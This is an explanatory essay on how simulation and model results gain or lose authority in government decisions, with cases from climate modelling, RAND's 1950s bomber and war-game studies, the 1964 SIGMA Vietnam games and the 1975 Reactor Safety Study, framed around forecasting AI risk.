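# How Simulation Results About AI Risk Gain and Lose Institutional Authority

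## What it means for a model to have authority

Governments make decisions about events that nobody has observed, such as a nuclear war, a new kind of reactor accident or the automation of AI research. To do so they rely on models, which are simplified representations that let people work out what would follow from a set of assumptions. Some of these models change laws, budgets and military plans while others change nothing, often for reasons that have little to do with how well anyone has tested them. The US Environmental Protection Agency once set emission limits for power plants with a computer model whose reliability it had made no effort to check. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) recounts how a federal appeals court found the government liable for this omission in 1986. In the Pentagon's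 SIGMA war games of 1964, officials played out a bombing campaign that failed to break North Vietnam's will, but the United States began the real campaign the next year.

A model's institutional authority is the weight its results carry in official decisions. Its empirical support is the evidence that its structure, inputs and outputs match the world. The emissions model had a lot of authority but, as far as the agency knew, hardly any empirical support.

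### Models, simulations, forecasts and scenarios

A model has a structure and inputs. In a model of a reactor accident, the structure sets out which failures lead to which leaks, and the inputs include how often each valve sticks. A simulation is a representation of a process that somebody runs to see what follows from its assumptions. It can be run by computer, by hand calculation or with people playing roles, so war games and climate programs are both simulations.

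A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, preferably by a given date so that it can be proved wrong. A scenario is a description of one possible course of events, with no probability assigned to it. The same model can produce either. An analyst who enters best guesses gets something like a forecast, and one who enters the worst plausible values gets a scenario.

Readers easily mistake a detailed scenario for a likely one. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson 2020), a Brookings Institution paper on the use of fiction and war games in planning, attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a detailed story more likely than a bare one. If two independent steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25%, yet a story that contains both feels more convincing than either step alone. The paper also cites the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher's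 finding that in 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, the US Air Force's research contractor, assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which she considered a very unlikely way for a war to start.

### Signs of authority, and how it goes

One sign of a model's authority that an outsider can look for is official endorsement. The geographer Mike Hulme gives an example in a chapter of Hastrup and Skrydstrup's *The Social Life of Climate Change Models* (2013). PRECIS, a regional climate model from the UK Met Office's Hadley Centre, spread to more than 100 countries, and one of its developers remarked that approval from the United Nations Development Programme had helped give it credibility. Another sign is citation in testimony, reports or negotiations. A PRECIS user in the Caribbean described using its results to persuade policymakers that 2°C of warming would do the region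 great harm. Citation alone is weak evidence, though, because an institution may cite a model mainly for show, and the sociologist Brian Wynne even treated some policy models as symbols.

An institution's reliance on a model is harder to fake when it commits more to the results. In the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress required the Army Corps of Engineers to find a ratio of benefits to costs above one before it could authorise any flood-control project, so a calculated number decided what the government was allowed to build. Models can also affect spending and the deployment of military forces. Kanwisher complained that the surprise-attack scenarios led the United States to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which raised the risk of an accidental launch.

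Similar models can carry very different weight in different countries. For its 2009 national climate scenarios, Britain relied almost entirely on one family of models from the Hadley Centre and turned their output into probabilities for areas five kilometres across. For their 2006 scenarios, Dutch scientists combined several kinds of model with historical records, local meteorological reasoning and expert judgement. Hulme's chapter treats this difference, which test scores alone would not have predicted, as one between two policy cultures, each with a strong scientific tradition.

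A model can lose its standing in several ways. The institution that endorsed it can formally withdraw the endorsement. A rival model can also produce a different answer, as happened in the fight over a dam on the Kings River in California. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration had decided that the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits would determine which agency built the dam, but the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation counted benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, the president backed the Bureau, and by 1940 neither calculation could settle which agency would build the dam. Politicians can also reject a result without offering another calculation.

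A model can also lose authority when events contradict it. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who fits S-shaped growth curves to historical data, projected in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Finally, a model can lose authority through neglect, when people stop citing it. This kind of loss is the hardest to date because nobody announces it.

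### Calibration, validation and sensitivity analysis

An invented example can show the three main tests. Suppose a weed is spreading in a large lake, and surveys find that it covers 10 hectares at the start, 15 after one year and 22 after two. An official wants to know how much it will cover after ten years. One modeller assumes that the weed multiplies by a constant factor every year. Another assumes that it grows only in shallow water, guesses that the lake has 100 hectares of shallow water, and uses an S-curve, 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.63^t), where t is the number of years.

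| Year | Survey (hectares) | Constant growth (× 1.5 a year) | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 22 | 22.5 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 41 | 50.6 | 41.4 |
| 10 | not yet known | 577 | 92 |

Calibration means adjusting a model's inputs until its results match existing observations. Both modellers have done this with the surveys up to year 2, the first choosing a factor of 1.5 and the second 0.63. Both models match those surveys to within a hectare, but their predictions for year 10 differ by a factor of six.

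Validation means checking a model's results against observations that the modeller did not use to build it. The year 4 survey can be used for this if nobody has tuned either model to it. Constant growth overshoots the survey by almost a quarter, while the S-curve comes within half a hectare. This is modest evidence for the S-curve, since a single survey cannot confirm the guess of 100 hectares.

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much the result changes. With a growth factor of 1.4, the constant-growth model gives 289 hectares after ten years; with 1.5 it gives 577, and with 1.6 it gives 1,100. An official who sees only the figure of 577 cannot tell that it depends so heavily on the first decimal place of one input. Replacing constant growth with the S-curve, a change of structure, affects the result even more.

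The first modeller may be tempted to lower the factor to 1.42. The model then gives 41 hectares in year 4, and the modeller can report that it matches all the data. Oreskes and colleagues found this practice common in hydrology. Modellers would label one part of their data "calibration" and the rest "verification", then adjust the model again when it failed to match the second part. Oreskes and colleagues regarded the second adjustment as more calibration and called the result "forced empirical adequacy".

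### Why an unprecedented event allows only partial tests

They argue more broadly that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, if to verify means to show that it is true. Part of the reason is logical. Even when observations match what a model implies, other models could have implied them too. A woman who always stays at home when it rains may also stay at home in sunshine, so finding her there doesn't prove that it is raining. The two weed models are a numerical example of the same problem.

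Oreskes and colleagues also distinguish closed systems from open ones. A mathematical proof is closed because the meanings of its symbols fix everything that matters. A model of groundwater, or of anything else outside mathematics, is open because it depends on incompletely known inputs, on measurements that already contain assumptions, and on many auxiliary hypotheses about what can safely be left out. When such a model fails, the modeller often cannot tell which assumption was wrong. When it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled each other. A good fit to the past also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Five hydrological studies compared old predictions with later events, and none found that its model had predicted them accurately. Oreskes and colleagues were writing about the earth sciences, but they added that the same was no doubt true of many economic and "artificial intelligence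 models".

In their view, models can still be confirmed to some degree, which grows with the number and variety of successful checks. Some researchers kept the word "validation." Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors thought models could be validated and others thought they could only be invalidated. Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary. Validation, in the sense used in the weed example, is a test that a model can pass or fail, and passing it does not make the model true.

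Researchers cannot test a whole model of an unprecedented event against outcomes. They can check parts of it, such as how often a pump fails, how smoke absorbs sunlight, or how much faster a programmer works with an AI assistant. They cannot check the assumptions that connect those parts, such as whether two failures are independent, whether a relationship holds far outside the measured range, or whether the list of steps is complete. Climate modellers can compare their forecasts with new data, but they have to wait a long time for it. In 1988, a NASA team led by James Hansen forecast that the world would warm by 0.26°C per decade. Twenty years later the observed rate was 0.18°C, though a later assessment cited in Hulme's chapter judged that the forecast had shown real skill despite the overshoot. No comparable record can exist for a nuclear war, or for a takeoff, in which AI speeds up its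 own development or economic growth, until one has happened.

Agreement between models is a poor substitute for such a record when the same experts built them with the same algorithms and calibrated them on the same data, because they may all share the same errors.

### Why numbers persuade anyway

If the evidence is this thin, the appeal of the results needs some other explanation. The historian of science Theodore Porter traces it to the position of the officials who use them. His *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) argues that people turn to impersonal rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. His main case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which had long judged projects informally for congressional committees whose members wanted dams and canals in their own districts. Then electric utilities and railways, which stood to lose business, sent representatives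 to the hearings to demand that the Corps disclose its sampling methods, freight estimates and interest-rate assumptions. These opponents rarely won, but they made informal judgement very hard to defend. After the Kings River dispute, the Bureau of the Budget pushed the agencies towards uniform methods, and the agencies had to bring in economists to apply them.

On this account, a number carries weight because it seems not to depend on who produced it. Porter calls this a power "grounded in a presumption of impotence". In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, he says the hope is that any two experts would have come to the same result. A rule can satisfy that hope and still be wrong, because two experts who follow the same faulty procedure will agree. Jerome Ravetz's *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), a review of Porter's book on the subject, gives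 the calculations supporting the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, as an extreme case, calling them "numeric mystification with no foundation in reality".

Porter explains why an official wants a number. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who has studied nuclear missile guidance, helps explain why an official who has one may doubt it less than its author does. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie 1998) argues that uncertainty about a technology is lowest at a middle distance from where the knowledge is made, rather than rising steadily with distance. The makers have doubts because they know which parts are guesses. People who are committed to the technology and use its results, but did not build it, have the fewest doubts. Doubt rises steeply again among outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise.

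Climate modelling illustrates the "certainty trough", the pattern in which a model's users tend to trust it more than its makers do. The climate modeller Reto Knutti warned in 2010 that models might converge through tuning and peer pressure, without any gain in understanding. That year the public intellectual Clive Hamilton wrote of the "relentless logic" by which the models prove that the poor will suffer most. The trough describes who tends to be confident, but it does not settle who is right. Makers can grow attached to a model after ten years of work on it, and a hostile outsider may have spotted a real flaw.

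Admitting doubt also does not always reduce a model's authority. According to *Representing uncertainty in global climate change science and policy*, uncertainty tends to challenge the authority of climate science, but much depends on how scientists talk about it when they advise policymakers. Ravetz's review goes further for environmental risk assessment, where everybody knew that values and assumptions shaped the calculations. He thought that admitting this made the field stronger.

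### Views of history inside AI forecasts

Forecasts about AI add a complication, because people disagree about which past the future will resemble. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the disagreement depends less on technical facts than on three other questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. On the last question, they argue that progress compounds if new ideas grow faster than bottlenecks, the obstacles that each advance creates, and stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster.

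Fisher and Severini's clearest example is a long dispute between Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, and Modis, the forecaster of internet use. Kurzweil sees exponential growth throughout the history of technology, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve. As in the weed example, the early data cannot settle the question because the two curves look alike at first. Expert surveys do not avoid the problem either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based the timelines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* on surveys. One had a 31% response rate, and about 68% of its respondents came from conferences that its creators had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that the respondents reintroduced the beliefs Bostrom wanted to avoid.

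These arguments are persuasive about the very long run but weaker over a few years, because over that period the two curves imply different measurements that someone can take. The question about biological intelligence also matters less to a forecaster than to a philosopher, because a machine that does a researcher's work has the same effect on the pace of research whether or not its intelligence is genuine.

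### Deserved and undeserved

A model's authority is deserved when it is proportionate to the empirical support for how officials use the model. A rough model can deserve some weight if the decision needs only a rough answer and its users know the model's limitations. A true result can also have undeserved authority. The agency had no grounds for thinking its emission limits were sensible, although they may have been, and the court did not find that the emissions model was wrong.

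A model can also lose authority whether or not it has been tested against events. Modis's estimate of internet use deserved to lose its standing, because people went on connecting after he had predicted they would stop. The two agencies' benefit figures for the Kings River lost their standing because they contradicted each other, without either being tested in that way. The contradiction alone could not show which agency, if either, had measured the benefits properly.

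## RAND's bomber studies and the war games of the 1950s and 1960s

During the Second World War, British and American scientists improved military tactics by studying the records of recent fighting. One British group worked out why aircraft were destroying so few German submarines. Aircrews set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down, because a submarine could dive about that far if its crew saw the aircraft early. But pilots couldn't locate a submarine that deep and almost always missed it. The submarines they could hit had less warning and were still only about 25 feet down. When aircrews changed the setting to 25 feet, the results were so good that captured submariners thought the British had a new explosive.

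General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, wanted to keep such scientists at work in peacetime. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* (2026) reports that he used $10 million left from his wartime research budget to start the organisation that became the RAND Corporation. RAND still advises governments, and in 2026 it published a report on forecasting artificial general intelligence. Its early staff had access to military secrets but took no direct orders from officers. Unlike the submarine hunters, they had no records of the kind of war they were studying, because there had never been an atomic war between two armed sides.

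RAND's answer was systems analysis, which means using calculation to compare whole ways of doing a military job, including their costs and the enemy's likely response. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* traces this use of the term to Edwin Paxson, a RAND mathematician who also led the method's first big failure.

### Paxson's 400,000 combinations

Paxson's team looked for the combination of bombers and bombs that would let the Air Force do the most damage per dollar in a single strike on the Soviet Union. According to Hounshell's (1997) *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, they ran calculations for more than 400,000 combinations and finished soon after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. They concluded that the best choice was a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers much like those of the Second World War.

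The criterion strongly affected the result, because in a campaign with only one strike it hardly matters whether an aircraft can return and fly again. The team also left out the United States' shortage of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. In an invented example, a cheap bomber costs 1 unit and has a 40% chance of reaching its target, while an advanced one costs 3 units and has a 70% chance. A budget of 300 units buys 300 cheap bombers, which deliver 120 bombs, or 100 advanced ones, which deliver 70. But if the country owns only 100 bombs, the cheap bombers deliver 40 and the advanced ones still deliver 70. The ranking depends on whether money or bombs run out first, and checking another 400,000 aircraft designs would not reveal this.

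Air Force officers, almost all of them pilots, hated the study. They had hoped that RAND would recommend an aircraft that flew faster and farther than any existing one. On the evidence, the study deserved little authority. Its real faults and the officers' dislike both counted against it, and it's hard to say how much each contributed to its rejection.

RAND's researchers afterwards spent a lot of time on what they called the specification problem, which was what an analyst should maximise or minimise. A second large study, on air defence, also failed. RAND then gave up its hope of a general science of air warfare and moved to narrower questions, such as where the Air Force should keep its bombers.

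### Where to keep the bombers

The Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters in Washington, put the question about bases to RAND in 1951. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), known as R-266, took as given the bombers that the Air Force had already ordered. They included about 1,600 medium bombers, nearly all B-47s, which could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Soviet industry lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from bases in the United States. Under the existing plan, the medium bombers would therefore be stationed mostly there in peacetime and move to bases abroad when war broke out.

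The team, led by the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter, compared four ways of getting the same aircraft to the same targets. For each, it added up the cost of a whole campaign, including tankers, fuel, base defences, and bombers lost to Soviet fighters in the air or Soviet bombs on the ground.

| System | Where the bombers operated from in war | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Bases near the Soviet Union | Cheap to reach targets, but the enemy could destroy most of the force on the ground |
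| Intermediate overseas bases | Bases farther back | The worst overall: long flights, and little or no safer against atomic attack |
| Air refuelling | The United States | Safer, but the tankers cost far too much |
| Ground refuelling | The United States, with short stops abroad | The most targets destroyed for the money |

Distance accounted for part of the result. If tankers refuelled B-47s in the air, the force cost three times as much at 3,600 miles as at 1,750 miles, and ten times as much at 5,200. A refuelling base added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers. For a summer campaign to destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets, the air-refuelled force cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refuelled one.

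The rest of the result came from aircraft losses on the ground. Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated that a surprise Soviet attack with 120 bombs on bases in the United States could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers. If crews had enough warning to fly the bombers away, losses would be below 20%. In a force of 1,600, 240 to 400 bombers would survive without warning and more than 1,280 with it. Crews abroad would seldom have time to get away, because about five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea and enemy aircraft could approach over water. A bomber that landed only to refuel would spend just two or three hours on a base near enemy territory, and the enemy would have to guess which base and when.

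A package of radar, interceptors, shelters and wider parking at the overseas bases would also have raised the purchase cost of each bomber by 30% but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35%. These figures imply that the package would have doubled a bomber's chance of surviving (1.30 ÷ 0.65 = 2). The team still preferred to move the aircraft out of danger, because an enemy could destroy a shelter with a bigger bomb and attack extra bases with more bombs.

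This preference is the strongest part of the study. The team admitted that "we have no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956", so it used sensitivity analysis. Against 30 Soviet bombs and 200 bombers, the advanced overseas system cost more than ground refuelling but less than air refuelling. Against 120 bombs and 400 bombers, it cost as much as air refuelling. Ground refuelling was the cheapest in both cases, so an official could accept the recommendation without believing any particular estimate of Soviet strength. All four systems used the same aircraft, so most errors about Soviet air defences affected them alike and did not change the ranking.

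The analysis acknowledged several limits. It tested most campaigns against one set of industrial targets, and it conceded that overseas bases would be better placed for attacks on an advancing army. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) said that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles arriving with almost no warning. Nobody could validate the main result, because no Soviet attack took place. American intelligence in the mid-1950s also overestimated how many long-range bombers the Soviet Union would build. That error weakens the case for urgency more than it weakens the ranking, because ground refuelling did best against small Soviet forces as well as large ones.

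### Why the Air Force listened

Paxson had told officers which aircraft to buy, while Wohlstetter's team told them how to protect the aircraft they had chosen. The team's recommended system required no new budget and did not threaten anyone's favourite aircraft. It needed roughly the planned number of bombers, somewhat fewer tankers, and overseas sites already in the Air Force's programme. The team argued that it would be easier to carry out than the original plan.

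The team also addressed the objection that bombers based overseas could strike faster. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, noted that a force based abroad might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force at home, and that the Air Force cared a great deal about speed, although most of RAND's calculations left it out. The 1954 study found that even if each overseas bomber flew twice as often, the home-based force would destroy targets faster for the same money, because the overseas force had to spend so much on supplies, defences and aircraft that would never leave the ground.

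RAND also campaigned to persuade the Air Force. *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's*, a 1956 follow-up, records that General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked the team in 1952 to speed up, and that the team briefed its results "extensively throughout the Air Staff" and at various commands. Histories of RAND usually put the number of briefings at 92. The Air Staff had its own committee analyse the study in September 1953. By the time the full report appeared in April 1954, officers had been arguing about the study for more than a year, and the plan was already changing. Some medium-bomber wings were to stay in the United States and refuel abroad.

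The study's part in causing this change is less clear than its fame suggests. The growing Soviet stockpile was already pushing the Air Force to rethink its bases, as Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged. Hounshell thinks the study probably influenced Air Force policy more than any other RAND study up to 1962, but complains that historians have treated it as typical of RAND when it was a small part of RAND's work. The change was also incomplete. In 1956 RAND still judged that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent a large American counterattack, and it proposed some fifty further measures, which would cost about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence.

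What officials accepted from RAND depended on their existing plans as well as on RAND's access to them. Early in 1952, RAND analysts briefed the government on the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet tested. Ernst Plesset, the head of RAND's physics division, had arranged for their study to be ready when the Los Alamos weapons laboratory announced that such a bomb was feasible. They estimated that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would wipe out the 50 largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. President Truman and the secretaries of defence and state heard the briefing. American Heritage reports that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, then dropped his opposition to the weapon. But Bernard Brodie, a strategist who helped write the briefing, had concluded that bombing targets inside the Soviet Union with such weapons would amount to national suicide. Few listeners took up that point. Many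 liked his other suggestion, that the new bomb could stop the Red Army on the battlefield, because it agreed with what they already meant to do.

In its 1956 report, RAND criticised high-level war games whose results had reassured officials. In these games, a Soviet attack devastated the United States but left it able to hit back hard. The designers had assumed a fixed amount of warning, which determined the result, and RAND argued that they should have let the players on the Soviet side try to reduce that warning.

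### Two Cold War Games

At about the same time, two groups inside RAND built games that covered diplomacy, trade and alliances as well as war. Both groups called theirs the Cold War Game, but the outcomes were very different. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, reconstructed both games from RAND's archives.

RAND's mathematicians played their war game in 1954, in two-week sessions. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another and go to war, and each could see the others' boards. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted experts to help build the model but not to use their intuition while playing. A player was to behave like "an analogue computer", taking in the situation and producing a decision. Helmer thought that if players imitated the reactions of real countries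 closely enough, the outcome could predict the consequences of an American strategy.

The game led to nuclear war several times. In one run, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged hydrogen bombs in their opening moves, and a third player, representing an artificial Middle East, then occupied both. The final run covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous and made their own, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last game occupied thirteen people, including three senior State Department diplomats, for most of a month. Players represented governments they knew well and had to act as they judged those governments would, except for the American team, which could try whatever strategy it thought best. Players had no fixed list of moves. They moved in secret, referees decided how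 much each side learned, and a group called the Committee on Nature introduced famines, technical discoveries and the deaths of important people. No one used a nuclear weapon. One participant recalled a "sense of crushing responsibility", and people who had called for bold policies in print played cautiously.

Emery argues that realism produced the restraint. He thinks players in the social scientists' games felt the weight of their decisions and imagined the victims, while the mathematicians had turned a hydrogen bomb into percentages in a table. He admits that the mathematicians' motives are uncertain and that they may just have been testing the limits of the game.

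The designers' damage table also suggests a more mundane explanation. An attack destroyed half of the target's capital and 30% of its population if the attacker had not been hit earlier that year and nobody had bombed the target the year before. Otherwise, it destroyed 30% of the capital and 15% of the population. If several attacks hit a country in one year, only the largest loss counted. These rules rewarded whoever struck first and limited the damage, so a calm player who felt as much horror as the diplomats might still have bombed early.

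The social scientists' game also favored a cautious result, because players had to predict what cautious governments would do and referees could disallow moves they found unreasonable. The two games differed in their rules, players, secrecy, length and purpose, and no one repeated them with only one feature changed, so the contrast between their results doesn't show which group better understood nuclear war.

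Later games provide somewhat better evidence. The social scientists' format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the political scientist Reid Pauly has studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972 that descended from it. Players used nuclear weapons in only two. Of the 77 participants who answered a question about their emotional involvement, nearly two-thirds reported that it was intense or extreme, which fits Emery's account. But Pauly found that players mostly held back for reasons of deterrence, practicality and reputation, and seldom made explicitly moral arguments. Restraint seems to be a robust result of this kind of game, but the evidence that emotion causes it is weaker.

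The mathematicians had promised prediction, which officials might have been expected to want, but their game ended up as an educational experience that helped push RAND towards computer-run games. The social scientists remained on the edges of RAND, yet their format interested the State Department as a way to train diplomats. One of the diplomats in the last run came away impressed, which gave them a good route into the department. Herbert Goldhamer, one of the designers, valued the game for the arguments players had along the way and had never meant it to be a quick and effective test of strategies. The format gained a place in government partly because it was not a means of prescribing policy.

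### Vietnam, played in advance

That modesty became a problem in 1964, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, ran two games on Vietnam, SIGMA I in April and SIGMA II in September. These too were free-play games, with officials in opposing teams and a control group that ruled on the consequences of moves. The September players were unusually well placed to act on the results. They included McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser; John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official; General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

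The American team put growing pressure on North Vietnam, hoping its leaders would stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The team playing North Vietnam sent more men south instead. Bombing did less than its advocates expected, because North Vietnam was mainly a farming country with little industry to destroy. The Americans were drawn towards sending ground troops and found it hard to stop. The real bombing campaign, which began in March 1965, lasted more than three years and did not end North Vietnam's support for the war.

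Some players did not act on what they had seen because they drew a different lesson from it. LeMay and other officers thought gradual bombing was the mistake and wanted a heavy attack from the start. LeMay took the result as evidence for more bombing. The games had mostly played out gradual pressure, so they could not show whether a sudden heavy attack would have worked.

The games also had no client who needed their result. The Air Staff had asked RAND where to put its bombers and could accept any of the options. By the autumn of 1964 the military had drawn up a list of 94 targets in North Vietnam, and Johnson's advisers were discussing when to start bombing. Most of them hardly considered withdrawal a serious option. A warning that bombing would fail left them to choose between defeat in South Vietnam and a bigger war, neither of which they wanted.

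Bundy's own reasoning suggests, more simply, that he favoured bombing whether or not he expected it to succeed. In February 1965 he sent Johnson a memorandum in favour of bombing that put the odds of success somewhere between 25% and 75%. It said the policy would be worth it even if it failed, because he thought the United States would lose more by appearing not to have tried. Someone who reasons this way can believe everything that happened in a war game and still go ahead, since a forecast of failure changes a decision only if the decision depends on success. So it would be wrong to describe the SIGMA games simply as a prediction that nobody believed.

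The officials also have a fair defence, because the outcome of a single war game deserves little weight as a forecast. A game plays out one scenario once, with Americans guessing how the government in Hanoi thinks, and different players might have reached a different outcome. If a game could bind a president, whoever wrote its opening scenario would be making policy. Goldhamer would probably have agreed that a game should not have that power.

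This defence justifies discounting the game's outcome better than it justifies discounting the arguments made during play. The claim that North Vietnam had too little industry for bombing to hurt did not depend on who played which role. Without believing that games predict wars, analysts could check the claim against ordinary facts about the country's economy and ask LeMay's supporters what a heavier attack would destroy that a lighter one would not.

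The SIGMA games have more standing now than they had in 1964 because the war went much as the players had feared. But the Pentagon ran many games in those years, and people rarely mention the ones in which players foresaw crises that never came. Two successes that historians picked out afterwards are therefore weak evidence of how often such games are right.

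## The Reactor Safety Study, endorsed in 1975 and partly disowned in 1979

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to know the total probability of a disaster across all the ways it could happen. A war game couldn't supply this because it follows one course of events at a time. The Commission's best-known study of reactor accidents, WASH-740 of 1957, described a worst case of 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage, and the only probability attached to it came from a poll of experts. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how attempts to improve on that poll failed. One calculation from the 1960s allowed for a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation. Another was so optimistic that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one. An update of WASH-740, which the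 Commission did not publish, raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because newer reactors were larger.

In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both probabilities and consequences. Its general manager hoped the new study would make people forget WASH-740. James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, added a section comparing reactors with cars, aeroplanes and other everyday dangers. The commissioners approved the full study in May 1973, after Rasmussen, who had done little of the analysis by then, gave a rough estimate that the chance of a core melt with serious health effects was one in a million.

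### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers now call Rasmussen's method probabilistic risk assessment. It estimates the chance of a disaster by breaking it into steps and combining their probabilities, so it needs records of broken pumps and stuck valves but not of past disasters. Its event trees start with one initial failure and follow its consequences, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. Its fault trees start with the failure of a system and trace its possible causes. Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme.

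In a made-up example, a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity about once in ten years. Either of two diesel generators can then run the cooling pumps, and if both fail, a single steam-driven pump can cool the core without electricity. The core melts only if all three machines fail. The event tree therefore has two branch points: whether emergency power works and, if it doesn't, whether the steam pump does.

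The analyst uses the fault tree to calculate the chance that emergency power fails. A generator fails if it won't start (2 chances in 100) or if somebody has left its fuel valve closed (1 in 100), so the analyst adds the two chances and gets about 3 in 100. Emergency power fails only if both generators do, so the analyst multiplies: 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. A melt also requires the steam pump to fail, which happens 1 time in 100, so the chance of a melt is 0.0009 × 0.01, or 9 in a million outages. With an outage every ten years, that is one melt in about 1.1 million years.

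Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose the three generators share a fuel tank, and the fuel is contaminated in one outage out of 200. Or suppose their control cables all run through one room, and there is a fire in that room during one outage in 1,000.

| What the analyst counts | Chance that an outage ends in a melt | Average time between melts |
|---|---|---|
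| Independent failures only | 0.000009 | 1.1 million years |
| Independent failures and contaminated fuel | 0.000059 | 170,000 years |
| Independent failures and a cable-room fire | 0.001 | 10,000 years |

The fire makes a melt about a hundred times more likely, even though every failure rate in the original tree was correct. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Somebody has to think of the fire, because better data on generators and valves would not reveal it.

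### What the study estimated

By the time Rasmussen's team finished, Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and given its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, took sixty people three years and cost about $4 million. The team analysed two reactors in detail and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the hundred reactors it expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance each year of a core melt at any of them.

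The draft's estimate of one in 17,000 was much worse than officials had expected. Wellock writes that it ended the hold "one in a million" had on regulators. The team also found that the risk came mainly from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, and much less from the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which had dominated safety planning.

The Reactor Safety Study was reassuring about the consequences of accidents. The team combined releases of radioactivity, types of weather and numbers of people exposed into 140,000 cases, and predicted that the most likely core melt would kill nobody in the short term. They estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance that a meteorite would. The executive summary, a booklet published with the main report, compared these results with more familiar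 dangers. Aeroplane crashes that killed at least 100 people happened about every two years, while 100 reactors would cause an accident that deadly once in 100,000 years. The booklet put a person's yearly chance of dying at one in 4,000 from motor vehicles and one in five billion from reactors.

Anyone can count aeroplane crashes from records, but the reactor figures came entirely from a calculation. The comparison also covered only deaths soon after an accident. The summary's figures imply fewer than ten such deaths for an accident with odds of one in a million per reactor per year, but another of its tables gives 170 extra cancers a year, or several thousand over a few decades. The team explained that it had no matching figures for the long-term harm done by fires or hurricanes, and that doctors would struggle to notice the extra cancers among 17,000 normal ones a year. Both points are fair,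 but neither justifies the NRC's claim to the public, in its press release, that reactors are 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to produce fatal accidents.

### Objections from inside and outside

Rasmussen had heard serious objections before he published. In November 1974 the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) wrote a long, friendly review of his draft. The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low, and thought the team had overestimated the odds of a core melt, partly by making some pipe breaks ten to a hundred times too likely. But they found no calculation behind the uncertainty ranges on the final risk figures, and called the treatment of earthquakes too shallow to support its conclusion. They objected that the common-cause calculations left out identical parts that fail together because of a shared design or manufacturing error. They also noted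 that a fire in a cable room might disable several systems at once, and added, "It is not apparent that this has been considered."

Four months later, on 22 March 1975, a fire broke out among the cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It disabled safety systems that engineers had counted as independent, partly because some cables were closer together than the rules allowed. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only source of extra water was a pump meant for another job. They repaired the valves in time. Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to an appendix of the final report, which still did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents.

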